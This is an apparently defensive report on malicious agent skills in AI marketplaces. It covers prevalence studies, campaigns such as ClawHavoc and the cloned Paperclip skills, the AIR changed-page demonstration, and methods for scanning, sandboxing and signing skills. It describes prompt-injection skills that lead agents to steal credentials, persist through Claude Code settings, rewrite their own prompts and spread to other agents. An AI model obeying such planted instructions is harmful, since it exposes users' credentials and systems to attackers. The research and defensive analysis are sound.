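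Other teams got very different results from the same registry. Snyk's *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills in a historical copy of ClawHub, but its reviewers did not have time to check everything their scanner flagged. *ClawdPwned* judged 49 of 2,556 skills, or about 2%, likely to be malicious. Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, cites Bitdefender's estimate of about 17% for the skills it analysed from the platform's first few weeks. Timing could explain much of the difference, since a copy of ClawHub made on 30 January would have missed most of the campaign.

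### The first large survey

The broadest early measurement predates ClawHavoc. In December 2025, Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills from two other marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short skills, skills not written in English, and 7,353 skills whose repositories had disappeared. Their scanner, SkillScan, flagged 8,126 of the remaining 31,132 skills.

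That is the source of the widely quoted figure of 26.1%, which is a share of the 31,132 skills analysed. Dividing by all 42,447 skills would give 19.1%, but would wrongly count every discarded skill as clean.

The survey calls a skill vulnerable if it matches at least one of 14 patterns. They fall into four groups: instructions that manipulate the model, code that sends data out, code that gains excessive access, and supply-chain weaknesses. "Vulnerable" therefore covers deliberate malice, carelessness and patterns that are merely risky, because SkillScan can't reliably tell them apart. Liu and colleagues did rank the patterns by severity, and the table counts each flagged skill once, at its highest level:

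| Severity | Examples | Skills | Share of 31,132 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Hidden instructions, harvesting of credentials, disguised code | 1,619 | 5.2% |
| Medium | Sending data to a fixed outside address, using administrator rights | 2,522 | 8.1% |
| Low | Dependencies with no fixed version, excessive permissions | 3,985 | 12.8% |

Nearly half of the flagged skills had only low-severity patterns. The 26.1% figure counts a skill that doesn't pin a library's version the same as one that steals passwords.

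The 5.2% counts skills with high-severity patterns, which the survey says strongly suggest malice but don't prove it. When the team reviewed the 87 riskiest skills by hand, only 23 showed clear signs of malice. The rest could have been carelessly written, such as a backup tool that sends files to the wrong server. The survey could also have missed malicious skills. Platforms and users tend to delete them once they discover them, so the 7,353 missing skills may have included an unusually large number.

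Skills with scripts did worse. SkillScan flagged 40.6% of them, compared with 24.2% of skills that contained only instructions. Liu and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 2.12. Odds are the flagged share divided by the unflagged share:

- **With scripts:** 0.406 / 0.594 ≈ 0.68
- **Without scripts:** 0.242 / 0.758 ≈ 0.32

Liu and colleagues describe skills with scripts as "2.12× more likely" to be vulnerable than skills without them, but 2.12 is the ratio of the odds. The probability is only about 1.7 times as high, at 40.6% compared with 24.2%. Some of the difference may come from the scanner, because malicious code is easier to recognise than malicious instructions written in prose. SkillScan found manipulative instructions in only 0.7% of skills, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of detecting them.

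### Skills confirmed as malicious

A stricter study, *Do Not Mention This to the User* (2026), started with 98,380 skills. An automated check of their contents flagged 4,287 as suspicious. The researchers then tested candidates in a sandbox to observe their behavior and confirmed 157 as malicious, or 0.16% of the original 98,380.

This is consistent with the 26.1% because the studies counted different things. Liu and colleagues estimated how many skills contain something that deserves a review, while the second study counted only deliberate abuse confirmed by behaviour, not negligent flaws. A company could use the first number to estimate its reviewing workload. The second is closer to the chance that a randomly chosen skill is malicious, but it is probably too low. The sandbox never tested malicious skills that the first check had missed, and some skills may act maliciously only under conditions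 that don't occur during the test.

A third study, *MalSkills* (2026), gives a similar result. It applied a scanner to Wild-Skills-150K, a collection drawn from seven registries. The scanner flagged 620 skills, and two of the researchers examined each one and confirmed 400. If the collection is as large as its name implies, that is about 0.3% of it. The confirmed skills came from all seven registries, including three that advertise their own security checks.

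Most of these attacks were designed to steal data. *MalSkills* classifies 89.8% of its confirmed cases as data theft. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) examined 82 skills that combined a harmless cover story with a hidden attack, and found that most either stole credentials or installed malware. Others disabled safety controls or intercepted every message the user sent. In one case, the agent's requests passed through an attacker-controlled server, exposing stock symbols, portfolio identifiers and login tokens.

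### Three marketplaces and three rates

By March 2026, marketplaces were scanning skills automatically and showing users the results. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that ClawHub labelled 46.8% of its skills suspicious, Skills.sh 23.0% and SkillsDirectory 6.0%.

Much of this gap comes from the scanners, because each marketplace uses different ones. Holzbauer and colleagues ran the same Cisco scanner on skills from two of the marketplaces, and it flagged 16.7% on ClawHub and 14.0% on Skills.sh. A second tool they built on GPT-5.3 produced a wider gap, 38.8% to 27.3%, so the skills themselves may also differ somewhat between marketplaces.

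The scanners rarely flagged the same skills. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills from Skills.sh, and 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner. Of those, 72% were flagged by only one scanner, and only 33 skills were flagged by all five.

Holzbauer and colleagues suspected that many of these alarms were false because scanners look at a skill in isolation. A skill that reads cloud passwords looks alarming alone but may be normal in a project for managing cloud servers. To test this, they drew a random sample of skills that both the Cisco scanner and their own tool had rated as high-risk, and compared 2,887 of them with the surrounding GitHub projects. They checked whether each skill's purpose matched the project's documentation and code, and whether the project looked malicious. Only 15 skills (0.52%) remained suspicious.

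The 0.52% applies only to a sample that scanners had already flagged, so it isn't the share of all skills that are malicious. The test also excluded ClawHub, which stores skills itself and doesn't link them to a GitHub project, so it gives no reason to dismiss alarms on that marketplace, which ClawHavoc hit. As a check, two researchers inspected 18 of the flagged repositories and considered all of them harmless, but a sample that small could easily come from a group in which one in ten was malicious.

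The study also found a weakness that scanning a skill's text would not reveal. Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly link to GitHub repositories. If a repository's owner changes their account name, a stranger may be able to register the old name and publish different content at the same address. Seven abandoned repositories could be taken over this way, which would have affected 121 skills. The median number of downloads for these skills on Skills.sh was 25, but one had 2,032.

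### A few attackers behind most samples

Counting skills can exaggerate the number of separate attacks. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing scanners, includes 703 malicious skills collected from ClawHub. They came from 50 accounts, but two of those accounts published 569 of them, or 81%. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% relied on a fake prerequisite, the method used in ClawHavoc. About a third targeted cryptocurrency owners, and most of those came from a single account.

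The search method probably increased this concentration, because Guo and colleagues started from skills others had already reported and then looked for more by the same authors. However, Antiy's count is just as lopsided, with two accounts responsible for 1,067 of its 1,184 packages. Guo and colleagues also found that 86 of the 157 skills confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User* came from one upload of near-identical fakes of commercial brands such as Spotify and DocuSign.

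Prevalence figures are therefore unstable, especially for small registries, where one person with an upload script can double the malicious share in an afternoon and the registry can reverse the increase by deleting one account. When most malicious skills come from one campaign, scanner tests are also misleading, because a tool that recognises only that campaign will appear to catch nearly everything.

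Only 12 of the 703 skills attacked the agent itself rather than the computer it ran on. One, called project-init, added a command to Claude Code's settings so that every later session would download and run the attacker's code, even if the user never opened the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's prompt to give it a new purpose, which included spreading the same instructions to other agents. Such skills have no counterpart among ordinary malicious packages, so defences borrowed from package registries are less likely to catch them.

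### The cloned Paperclip skills

In August 2026, TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that one family of malicious skills had reached 1.7 million downloads. The figure comes from Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain*, which describes an attack on users of Paperclip and Browser Use, two popular AI tools.

On 2 July, the attacker copied Paperclip's entire source code into a GitHub account with a nearly identical name. The project's skills appeared on Skills.sh three days later as harmless copies of the originals. On 11 July, after the skills had gained thousands of installs, the attacker added malicious setup instructions. The skills reached eighth place on the marketplace's trending list that same day.

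The main skill files still described legitimate tasks. The hostile command was in a separate setup guide, which the agent would open only when it needed to install or start Paperclip. The command would download and run a program that searched more than 100 places for passwords, cloud credentials and access keys and sent what it found to the attacker.

The 1.7 million is a total of install counters, and Zenity Labs stresses that it doesn't represent individual users. The counters suggest a much lower number of installs. On 11 July, the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and the six skills together showed 46,600, almost exactly six times as many. Several later showed nearly 300,000 each. These counts would make sense if most people installed all six skills at once. In that case, there were closer to 300,000 installs of the set, by an unknown number of people.

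The same attacker also published two malicious packages on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Security researchers caught the first in under two hours and the second within an hour. The skills stayed up for three weeks after they turned malicious, until Zenity Labs noticed them on 1 August and reported them. Vercel, which runs Skills.sh, and GitHub's owner Microsoft removed them within 12 hours, but copies may still be on users' machines.

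The context check that Holzbauer and colleagues used might well have cleared these skills. It compared a skill with its project's README and up to three other files. Here the attacker had copied the skills and made a faithful copy of the genuine project, so the skills matched the project.

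## Examining a skill before it is installed

Registries and companies can examine a skill in several ways, which differ in cost and in the attacks they miss. It makes sense to run the cheap checks on every skill and save the expensive ones for skills that remain in doubt. The table lists the stages roughly in order of cost:

| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
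| Hash lookup and malware signatures | The skill's files | A match with known malware, or no match | New malware and harmful prose |
| Static rules | Code and text, without running them | A list of suspicious patterns | Whether the skill has a good reason for them |
| Classification by a language model | Instructions and code, often with earlier findings | A verdict, usually with reasons | Behaviour that appears only when the skill runs |
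| Comparison of declared and actual behaviour | Description, instructions and code | Undeclared and unused capabilities | Misuse of a declared capability |
| Trial run in a sandbox | The skill, a test agent and dummy data | A record of actions and a verdict | Actions the agent doesn't take during the trial |

Recall is the share of malicious skills a check catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless skills it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct. Precision also depends on how common malicious skills are in the collection, so a scanner with high precision in a test may have very low precision in a registry where malicious skills are rarer.

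### Known malware

A hash lookup compares each file's hash with the hashes of known malware. It takes almost no time, but it detects only exact copies. A malware signature describes a distinctive sequence of bytes or text, so one signature can match many variants of the same program.

ClawHub scans skills with VirusTotal, a Google service that runs files through many antivirus engines. *SkillProbe* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that ClawHub does this after publication and also has a language model check the code. Together, the two checks find known malware, passwords written into code, and obvious prompt injection, but they don't show whether a skill's documentation matches its code.

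VirusTotal does well against the attacks that dominated ClawHub in early 2026. Guo and colleagues ran it on the 703 real malicious skills in MalSkillBench, and it flagged 87.9% of them. It caught 99.3% of the 609 skills that delivered malware, but only 3 of the 33 that Guo and colleagues classed as credential theft. A script that reads a password file and sends it somewhere can consist entirely of ordinary code, so an antivirus engine has little to recognise.

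### Rules for suspicious patterns

A static rule describes a suspicious pattern, such as a command that downloads a program and runs it immediately. A scanner searches a skill's files for these patterns without running anything. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) collected 115,209 existing rules and kept 58,674 after removing duplicates and rules that didn't work. They grade each match as low, medium or high severity and pass it on as evidence, because legitimate software also opens network connections and reads passwords.

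A match alone isn't enough to judge a skill. Liu and colleagues found vulnerabilities in 67.4% of the security-testing skills in one sample, but such skills may contain attack code because they are meant to test defences. The researchers also deliberately included extra examples of rare attacks in the sample, so the figure doesn't apply to the marketplaces as a whole.

Test results for the same rules can vary enormously. Cisco's open-source Skill Scanner can run with or without a language model. Truong-Le and colleagues and Guo and colleagues both tested it without one, as did Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, who used only its behavioural-analysis component:

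| Test | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 35.6% of 3,944 | 9.6% of 4,000 |
| Wu and colleagues | 35% of 404 | 18.1% of 502 |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | 91% of 80 | 55% of 60 |

The teams tested the scanner on different skills and set it up differently, including how they turned its alerts into a verdict. A scanner's published error rate therefore means little unless readers know how it was tested.

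### Classification by a language model

A language model can read a skill's instructions and code together and judge whether a suspicious action fits the task. SkillScan, the scanner behind Liu and colleagues' estimate that 26.1% of skills are vulnerable, combines static rules with classifiers from LLM Guard, an open-source toolkit. The team labelled 500 skills by hand, calibrated SkillScan on 300 and tested it on the other 200, where it reached 86.7% precision and 82.5% recall. The labels cover careless code as well as malice, so these figures measure how well SkillScan finds vulnerabilities in general, not malicious skills specifically.

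If the test figures hold for the whole survey, about 1,080 of the 8,126 flagged skills were false alarms, and SkillScan missed about 1,490 vulnerable ones. These errors largely cancel out, so the true share of vulnerable skills would be 27.4%, close to the published 26.1%. SkillScan may therefore be fairly good for estimating how common vulnerabilities are, though its result for any one skill is much less certain.

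Adding a language model to a rule-based scanner doesn't always improve it. In MalSkillBench, Guo and colleagues added GPT-5.4-mini to Cisco's scanner. Its recall rose from 35.6% to 92.7%, but its false alarms also rose, from 384 to 1,465 in 4,000. Truong-Le and colleagues added Qwen3:8B, a small model that can run on a company's own computer. In their test, recall fell from 91% to 85%, and false alarms rose from 33 to 40 in 60.

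Small models are still attractive, because a company may not want to send confidential code to an outside provider. Ou, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *SKILLLITE*, try to make them more reliable by giving them less to work out. Their system, SkillLite, works in four steps:

1. Fixed analysers search the whole skill for sensitive operations, concealed content and attempts to control the agent.
2. A small language model reads SKILL.md and infers which capabilities the task should need. Network access makes sense for a skill that deploys software, for example, but not for one that processes documents.
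3. The system combines the findings, their surrounding code and the expected capabilities in one report.
4. The model judges from the report whether each action is necessary, whether there is an innocent explanation, and how serious the risk is.

Ou and colleagues report an F1 score of 0.905 on MalSkillBench. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1. SkillLite scored 0.807 on a harder set of real malicious skills. It took between 19 and 29 seconds per skill across three benchmarks. When tested with five small models on those benchmarks, it did better than asking the same model directly for a verdict in all 15 comparisons. This suggests that organising the evidence matters a great deal when the model is small.

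A model that reads hostile text can be misled by it, so the model's verdict shouldn't be the only safeguard. Wu and colleagues describe a case in which the model judged a skill safe although the skill contained a hidden program for taking remote control of the computer. A fixed rule in their system overrode the verdict.

### Comparing what a skill declares with what it does

Wu and colleagues' system, Behavioral Integrity Verification, checks whether a skill does what its metadata declares. One skill they examined was described as a link to a messaging service, but its metadata contained an instruction for the agent to use it for every question. The skill also sent every interaction through a background script. A user reading the registry description would have had no reason to expect either behavior.

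The system uses a fixed list of 29 capabilities, such as reading files, sending data over the network and using credentials. For each skill, *D* is the set of capabilities that the metadata declares, and *A* is the set that the code and instructions actually use. (In Li and colleagues' account of the consent gap, *A* was broader and included everything the agent could do.) Code analysers and a language model fill in both sets, and the system then looks for two kinds of mismatch:

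- **Undeclared capabilities** are in *A* but not in *D*. If invoice-reconciliation declared only that it reads files, but its script also sent data to a server, network access would be undeclared.
- **Unused capabilities** are in *D* but not in *A*. They are less urgent, but they give a skill permissions that it doesn't need.

The system also traces some of the paths that data takes through the code. Reading a password, encoding text and contacting a server can each be harmless, but code that encodes a password and sends it to a server is much more suspicious.

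Wu and colleagues applied this to 49,943 skills from the OpenClaw registry and found 250,706 mismatches. At least 80% of the skills had at least one, so a registry that rejected every skill with a mismatch would lose most of its catalogue. The mismatches are unsurprising because the Agent Skills format doesn't require authors to list the permissions a skill needs.

Most mismatches seem to come from carelessness. Wu and colleagues' classifier labelled 163,754 mismatches, attributing 81.1% to oversight, a category that includes cases it could not decide, and 18.9% to malicious intent. It labelled 10% of file-access mismatches as malicious, compared with 96% of those involving instructions that manipulate the agent. Human reviewers checked a sample of the capability findings, but the team did not validate the intent labels. The classifier also rated 8.8% of the skills as malicious, about 55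 times the rate that *Do Not Mention This to the User* confirmed by running skills from other marketplaces. Its ratings are best used to choose which skills to review.

The team also used the comparison to detect malicious skills in a set of 906. It caught 92.8% of the 404 malicious skills and wrongly flagged 11 (2.2%) of the 502 harmless ones. However, 360 of the malicious skills were synthetic, and it caught only 28 (64%) of the 44 real ones. The same model, Claude Opus 4.6, caught 14 of those 44 when it read the skills without the structured comparison.

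A skill that declares network access can use it to steal data without the comparison finding a mismatch. Wu and colleagues' system records that data leaves the computer but not where it goes, so it treats a call to the skill's own service like a call to any other address. Because the system never runs the skill, it can also miss code whose behavior is determined only at runtime.

### Risks from combining skills

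Two skills may each pass every check and still be dangerous together. Suppose the accounts department installed a second skill that runs commands it finds in a report. If invoice-reconciliation copied text from invoices into its report, a hostile supplier could put a command in an invoice and the second skill would run it, even if both skills were written in good faith.

SkillProbe looks for skills that are risky in combination. Its first phase screens each skill with several tools, any one of which can block it. The second compares the skill's documentation with its code, much as Wu and colleagues do. The third gives each skill standard labels for its capabilities and looks for risky links between labels, such as one skill passing untrusted text to another that can run commands. Checking labels takes much less work than checking every pair of skills, since 2,500 skills form more than 3.1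 million pairs.

Guo, Chen and colleagues tested SkillProbe on 2,500 skills from ClawHub. More than 90% of the most popular skills failed, and all the high-risk skills formed one connected network of possible attack chains. A link between two skills doesn't mean that anyone has exploited it or that an agent would ever use them together. SkillProbe's high failure rate also makes it too strict to use as an automatic gate. Its third phase would probably be more useful to the company installing the skills, because the registry's operators can't know which other skills an agent already has.

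### A trial run in a sandbox

In a 2026 test, disguised versions of known malicious skills passed most install-time scanners, according to Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners*. A disguise changes how a skill looks, but a skill that steals data must still read the data and send it somewhere, and a trial run checks for those actions.

Before agent skills existed, researchers tested other add-ons by running them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (2026) cites Hulk, which ran 48,332 browser extensions in 2014, and SkillExplorer, which ran 30,801 voice-assistant skills in 2020. Agent skills are harder to test because a language model decides which instructions to carry out.

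*Cloak and Detonate* (2026) introduces SkillDetonate, which gives a skill to an ordinary agent inside a container. It records the agent's system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the operating system to open a file, start another program or use the network. When the agent tries to read a sensitive file, SkillDetonate supplies a labelled dummy value instead of the real contents. It then follows the label through files, programs and the model's own text.

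A skill fails the check if it sends labelled data to an outside address that is not on an approved list, writes outside permitted folders, or installs programs from untrusted sources. Turning off label tracking raised the false-positive rate from 2% to 16%, because harmless skills may also read sensitive files or use the network.

SkillDetonate caught 97% of synthetic attacks and 87% of real ones. The real attacks came from 622 of MalSkillBench's 703 skills, since the researchers left out 81 that their Linux sandbox could not reproduce. The 2% false-positive rate is less certain because it is based on 3 false alarms in 150 harmless samples, which appear to be 50 skills in three versions each. Even if all 150 were independent, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 5.7%.

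The sandbox offered little advantage on real malicious skills that were not disguised. SkillDetonate caught 87.6% of them, while the same agent caught 84.1% when simply asked whether each skill was malicious. The averages across disguised and undisguised versions were 87.3% and 73.4%. A SkillDetonate trial took about 153 seconds, while asking the agent took 38 seconds.

Most of SkillDetonate's misses happened because the agent read a malicious instruction and didn't follow it. In normal use that would be a good outcome, but a company's own agent may run on a different model that does follow the instruction. Other attacks failed during the trial because they needed an account, an access key or a server that no longer existed, and a few ran out of time.

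Truong-Le and colleagues combine a sandbox with the earlier stages. Their test agent tries a skill's safe functions with dummy files, skips dangerous actions and records the instructions to perform them. The system separates what happened from what the agent wrote. An agent's report that it refused to send a password isn't evidence that a password left the computer, but the instruction to send one counts as evidence against the skill if it came from the skill.

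Their system gives each suspicious pattern a score of 40, 70 or 100 and adjusts it for the quality of the evidence. The total is the highest score plus a tenth of each other score, plus up to 15 points for independent evidence, capped at 100. A 70-point pattern and a 40-point pattern therefore give 74 before any bonus. The small weight on additional patterns prevents many minor findings from looking like a serious attack. The researchers chose these weights themselves and did not test how much the results depend on them.

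A language model then classifies the skill using all the evidence. With only the skill's content, the system reached an F1 score of 0.70. Sandbox evidence raised this to 0.85, and adding static findings raised it to 0.89. The complete system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and flagged 5 of 60 harmless ones. Truong-Le and colleagues warn that a single run without malicious behaviour doesn't prove a skill harmless, since the agent may act differently next time.

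### How MalSkillBench ranks the detectors

MalSkillBench allows a more direct comparison because every scanner examines the same skills. Guo and colleagues supplemented their 703 real malicious skills with 27 from the test suites of existing scanners and 3,214 that they generated by inserting known attacks into harmless skills. They ran each generated skill in a sandbox and kept it if either a fixed check of the recorded evidence or a language model's judgement confirmed the attack. The benchmark also includes 4,000 harmless skills that were among the most downloaded on ClawHub.

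The table shows five of the 12 scanner configurations they tested:

| Scanner | Caught, all 3,944 | Caught, 703 real | False alarms in 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, with language model | 98.4% | At least 92% | 937 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with language model | 92.7% | 98.2% | 1,465 |
| Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard | 86.6% | 74.0% | 620 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 28.7% | 77.2% | 82 |
| VirusTotal | 21.6% | 87.9% | 4 |

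VirusTotal comes last on the full set but beats AI-Infra-Guard on real skills, because most of those delivered malware in similar ways. The full set gives rare attacks far more weight than they have in registries today, so it is more informative than the real skills about attacks that may become common, but less informative about current ones.

Most scanners caught a smaller share of attacks written in prose than of attacks written in code. AI-Infra-Guard caught 99.2% of attacks in code but 74.8% of those that relied on prompt injection. Cisco's scanner with a language model caught 96.5% and 83.1%, respectively. Sentry's scanner was the exception. It caught 97.6% of prompt-injection attacks, but it also flagged nearly a quarter of the harmless skills.

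VirusTotal's four false alarms may understate how often it flags harmless skills. Guo and colleagues chose harmless skills that had already passed ClawHub's screening, which includes VirusTotal, so skills that it wrongly flags were less likely to be in the test.

Tools from related fields did poorly. GuardDog, which looks for malicious Python and npm packages, caught only 15.4% of the malicious skills. DataSentinel, a defence against prompt injection, caught 99.7% but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Pairing a package scanner with a prompt-injection defence did not solve the problem. When an alarm from either tool was enough to flag a skill, the pairs with the highest recall flagged most harmless skills. Requiring both tools to agree
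 meant that the pairs with few false alarms missed nearly every attack. Guo and colleagues attribute these results to the fact that neither type of tool checks whether a command fits the skill's stated task, which often determines whether the command is malicious.

### Why most alarms would be false

Even a good scanner produces mostly false alarms when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 157 in every 98,380 skills are malicious, the rate confirmed in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, and that a scanner has SkillDetonate's 87% recall on real attacks and 2% false-positive rate. For 100,000 skills:

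- **Malicious skills:** 100,000 × 157 / 98,380 ≈ 160
- **Correct alarms:** 160 × 0.87 ≈ 139
- **False alarms:** 99,840 × 0.02 ≈ 1,997
- **All alarms:** 139 + 1,997 ≈ 2,140
- **Share of alarms that are correct:** 139 / 2,140 ≈ 6.5%

About 14 in 15 alarms would be false. The scan would still be informative, because a flagged skill would have a 6.5% chance of being malicious, about forty times the 0.16% chance before the scan. A skill that passed would have about a 1 in 4,700 chance of being malicious. But someone would have to examine the 2,140 flagged skills, which would take more than 1,000 hours at half an hour each.

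These figures come from different datasets, so 6.5% is only an illustration. The 157 malicious skills came from two marketplaces, the 87% from attacks on ClawHub, and the 2% from a synthetic benchmark. The base rate is probably too low, since the researchers ran only skills that an earlier check had flagged. With the same base rate and recall, the share of correct alarms would be between about 2% and 17% across the plausible range of SkillDetonate's false-positive rate.

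The result depends even more on how common attacks are. At the height of ClawHavoc, Koi Security judged 341 of ClawHub's 2,857 skills malicious. At that rate, about 85% of the same scanner's alarms would be correct. A registry could reasonably block flagged skills automatically during such a campaign and return to human review once it ends.

Higher recall doesn't make up for many false positives. Sentry's scanner caught 98.4% of the malicious skills in MalSkillBench, but if 157 in 98,380 skills are malicious, it would raise about 23,500 alarms per 100,000 skills, and fewer than 1% of them would be correct. With that many false alarms, people are likely to start ignoring the scanner's warnings.

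### Review or containment

*Cloak and Detonate* recommends treating static scanning as "hygiene, not a trust gate" and relying mainly on trial runs. Trial runs aren't fully reliable either. A skill can behave well during a trial and badly later, and the paper accepts that no sandbox can guarantee it has observed everything a hostile skill might do. SkillDetonate missed about 13% of the real attacks in its own test. Both methods also examine a skill at a single moment, and the cloned Paperclip skills turned malicious only after they had gained thousands of installs.

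Critics of review therefore put containment first. It limits what a skill can do after installation, whatever its author intended. If the harness blocks all unfamiliar network addresses, a script that tries to send invoices to one will fail even if every scanner passed it. The company doesn't have to recognise the attack in advance, which is a major advantage when attackers can keep changing a skill until scanners accept it.

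Review still removes known campaigns with little effort. Because a few accounts publish most malicious skills, recognising one attacker's methods can remove a large share of them. At the base rate used above, VirusTotal's results on real skills imply that it would raise about 240 alarms per 100,000 skills, of which about 140 would be correct. Its measured false-positive rate may be too low, but even with ten times as many false alarms, a registry would have only about 1,140 skills to check.

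Containment also can't block an action that the agent needs for its work. The accounts agent has to request payments, so a skill that changes the amount or the recipient could do serious damage without exceeding the agent's permissions. Reading the skill's instructions or testing it with dummy invoices might reveal this.

On the current evidence, containment is the safer main defence against a new or carefully targeted attack. Review works best against attacks that repeat, and registries are best placed to do it because removing a skill once protects every later user. A company that installs only a few skills can review them more thoroughly than a registry can, by reading every file and running several trials with the same model and tools its own agent uses.

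## Keeping an approved skill unchanged and within its permissions

A review covers a skill as it was on the day of the review. By the time an agent loads it, the publisher may have released new files, someone may have altered the installed copy, or a web page the skill refers to may have changed. Even an unchanged skill can lead an agent to do more than the reviewer expected. A company therefore needs controls that tie its approval to exact files and controls that limit what the agent can do while using the skill.

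### A page that changed after the scan

In June 2026, the security firm AIR showed that approving a skill does not cover later changes to the web pages it relies on. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR published a web-design skill with no harmful code in its folder. The skill's instructions were to install a design tool by following the documentation on an outside website, which AIR controlled. At first the site led to the tool's genuine documentation, and every scanner that AIR tried, including ones from Cisco and NVIDIA (Constantin, 2026), cleared the skill. After people had installed it, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a harmless script that only sent AIR the user's email address.

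AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, including some on corporate accounts. Nobody has independently confirmed this figure, and AIR was about to launch its own skill marketplace. The method is less doubtful, because the scanners examine only the submitted files. Anthropic had already warned in its documentation that outside content can change after a review.

AIR also made the skill look popular by getting it accepted into a repository with around 36,000 GitHub stars. The stars were for the whole repository, so they gave almost no information about the new skill.

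A company could have avoided the problem by copying the documentation into the skill's folder before the review, so that the approval covered it too. It could also have blocked the outside website.

### What signatures, hashes and provenance guarantee

Many skill installers download whatever a GitHub repository's main branch contains at that moment. Pinning the skill to a hash fixes this. Pinning it to a version label is not enough, because the repository's owner can usually attach the same label to different files.

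A lockfile extends pinning to a whole installation. It lists the exact version of every component, including those that other components need, and should also include each one's hash. If it records only names and versions, the installer will accept whatever files the registry supplies for those names and versions.

| Control | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The holder of a particular key signed exactly these files | Whether the files are harmless, or the key stolen |
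| Pinning to a hash | The files are the ones the company chose | Flaws in those files, and content they fetch later |
| Lockfile with hashes | Every computer gets the same set of components | Anything a script downloads when it runs |
| Sigstore | A particular account signed the files at a recorded time | Whether the account's owner is honest or still controls it |
| SLSA build level | How a build system produced the files, with increasing protection against tampering | Whether the source was malicious |

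Sigstore is a free signing service for open-source software. An author logs in with an existing account, and Sigstore issues a certificate valid for only a few minutes. It records the signature in a public transparency log. The author has no long-term secret key that someone could steal, but an attacker who takes over the account can sign skills as the author. The installer has to check that the signature came from the expected account, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for a malicious skill.

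SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades the evidence about how software was built. Build level 1 currently requires a record of the build, level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and level 3 requires the service to protect its signing keys and isolate builds from each other. This evidence is useful for compiled programs because users can't easily tell whether a program matches its source code. A skill made of prose and short scripts often has no build step, so knowing which repository and revision its files came from matters more.

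AIR's skill could have passed all five checks, because none of them covers an outside web page.

Pinning also blocks security fixes until the company reviews each update and changes the pin. Some installers skip this review and update skills automatically, even when the new version requires access to another password.

### Two registries with the same name

An installer that searches several registries can find different skills under the same name. Attackers exploit this through dependency confusion, which Alex Birsan documented for software packages in 2021.

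Suppose the accounts department keeps its reviewed copy of invoice-reconciliation 1.2.0 in a private registry, while its installer also searches a public one. An attacker publishes version 9.0.0 under the same name in the public registry. If the installer chooses the highest version, it installs the attacker's skill. Searching the private registry first helps, but some installers still move on to the public one when the private one doesn't have the requested version.

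The safest rule is to assign each skill name to one registry and stop the installation if that registry can't supply the skill. A hash in the lockfile would also expose the substitution, unless someone had created the lockfile after the installer chose the wrong skill. A signature check would catch it only if the check required the original author's signature.

### Tying the review to the loaded files

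Shen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills*, present SIGIL, a system that checks a skill against its review record whenever an agent loads it. SIGIL works in three stages:

1. **Submission.** The developer registers the skill and declares the tools and data it needs. SIGIL hashes the content together with the developer's identity, the previous version and the time. The result is the skill's identifier, so any change creates a new skill that needs its own review.
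2. **Audit.** At least five auditors examine the skill with methods of their choice and vote. Votes count in proportion to an auditor's reputation, and in the suggested setting SIGIL approves the skill if "safe" votes have at least 60% of the weight. The registry stores the result so that later changes are detectable.
3. **Loading.** A loader run by the AI provider is the only route by which a skill can enter the model's input. It verifies the skill against the registry and checks its permissions. The model can choose a skill but can't skip these checks.

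A company can use SIGIL without publishing a private skill. It can keep the files on its own computer and register only their hash, although the auditors still need to see an encrypted copy.

When several skills are active, the loader automatically allows only the permissions that all of them declared, within what the user is authorised to do. Anything else needs the user's approval. If one skill may read files and request payments and another may only read files, a payment request needs approval. This stops one skill from using another's permissions without the user's approval, but users may see many approval prompts when they combine skills with little in common.

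Shen and colleagues tested SIGIL on 1,079 skills collected from real sources. It reached 97.6% accuracy on skills that were malicious at submission, 95.1% on skills altered by their publisher after approval, and 100% on skills altered on the user's computer. It mitigated 90.2% of attacks that combined several skills. Fetching a skill took 52 to 158 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry.

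The perfect score for local changes is unsurprising because comparing hashes is a mechanical check. Judging a new skill is harder and depends on the auditors. SIGIL assumes that honest auditors hold most of the voting weight and that nobody has tampered with the loader. Its six classes of attack don't include AIR's attack of changing an outside page, which would leave the skill's identifier intact.

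The auditors' payments discourage attackers from creating many false auditors, but they also encourage honest newcomers to guess how the others will vote. A new auditor earns at most a tenth of the base reward for voting with the majority and loses twice the base reward for voting against it, so it has to agree with the majority more than 95% of the time to break even (2 / 2.1 ≈ 0.952).

Auditors who correctly object to a malicious skill may lose money even if a later audit proves them right. Suppose three of five equally weighted auditors approve such a skill. The two who object each lose two units. If a second audit overturns the approval, the other three forfeit six units in total, and the objectors share 40% of that, or 1.2 units each. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that such auditors may not fully recover their money, although they also gain reputation. The paper's game-theoretic analysis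 finds that honest auditing is the best long-run strategy, but the immediate payments reward agreeing with the majority, even when it is wrong.

An approval may also need to be withdrawn. A version found to be malicious still matches its hash, and deleting it from a catalogue doesn't protect people who already have a copy. Installers therefore need a way to learn that its status has changed. AgentHub, a research prototype of a registry for whole agents, records lifecycle events in an append-only log, and its search and installation functions follow the recorded status by default.

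### What a permission manifest contains

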